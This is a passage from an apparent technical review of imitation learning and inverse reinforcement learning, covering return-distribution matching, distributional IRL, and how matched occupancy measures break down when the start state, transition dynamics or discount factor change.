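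In 50 random environments with two states, two actions and five steps, both algorithms did better than two standard memoryless methods when the expert used memory. With 10,000 recorded runs, their average errors were 0.005 and 0.011, compared with 0.068 for each memoryless method. The memoryless methods did barely better than with 1,000 runs, as expected if no memoryless policy could match the expert. When the expert was memoryless, ordinary behavioural cloning did best, with an error of 0.003.

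In principle, a single reward can be enough if we compare whole return distributions. Lazzati and Metelli construct one that gives every combination of state, action and step a different power of ten. The return then identifies the entire run, so two policies with exactly the same return distribution on this reward have the same distribution over runs.

That guarantee is for exact matches. Many of the powers of ten are tiny, so very different runs can have almost the same return, and the Wasserstein distance barely reflects the difference. Total variation distance does reflect it, but matching the expert in that distance can take exponentially many recordings. With 11 states and seven steps, almost a million recordings still leave an expected error of at least 0.18 out of a maximum of 1 in some cases.

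If the learner doesn't know the reward, it can try to match the return distribution on every reward at once. Lazzati and Metelli prove that if the learner knows the transition probabilities, on the order of SAH³/ε² recordings are enough, up to logarithmic factors, where S and A are the numbers of states and actions. However, they give no practical algorithm for finding the policy.

Wu, Zhao and Wu (2025), in *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, try to recover an unknown random reward. Two random rewards with the same mean give every policy the same expected return, even if one is far more variable. They therefore look for a reward under which the expert's returns dominate the learner's, meaning the expert is at least as likely to exceed any given threshold. Dominance implies a mean return at least as high, but the converse is false, as in the coin-flip example, where the means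 are equal and neither policy dominates the other.

### Changed environments

Two policies with equal occupancy measures in one environment may have different ones in another. In the earlier example where the agent always starts in state 1, the expert stays in state 1 and switches in state 2, while the learner always stays. Their occupancy measures match because neither leaves state 1. If the start becomes uniform again, the expert spends 95% of its discounted time in state 1 and the learner 50%.

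A small change in the dynamics can have a similar effect. Suppose the expert and learner both still start in state 1, but "stay" now moves the agent to the other state 1% of the time. When the expert lands in state 2, it switches straight back, so it spends about 0.9% of its discounted time there at γ = 0.9. The learner tries to stay in state 2 and spends 7.6% of its discounted time there.

If two memoryless policies agree in every state, their occupancy measures stay equal under any start distribution, transition probabilities and discount factor. Equal occupancy measures guarantee this agreement if every state has positive occupancy in the original environment, as the uniform start ensures in the running example. Otherwise, the occupancy measures stay equal in a new environment only if it doesn't take the policies to states where they differ.

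Even if policies with memory visit every state and have equal occupancy measures, those measures can differ once the dynamics change. If action b in the coin-flip example is changed to end the run, the discounted frequency of a stays at 0.5 under the policy that flips once but falls to 0.09 under the policy that flips at every step. Changing the discount factor can also make equal occupancy measures differ. To match the ten-step policy, a memoryless policy must stop with probability 0.059 at each step under the original discount factor, but 0.096 at γ = 0.99.

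Even when the match persists, the expert's old behaviour may not suit the new environment. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, consider a learner that knows the expert's policy only in the states the expert visits. The new environment can have a different start, dynamics and discount factor, and a limit on costs. They infer rewards that explain the expert's behaviour, then plan with the average of a bounded set of these rewards, because many rewards explain the same behaviour but lead to different policies in the new environment.
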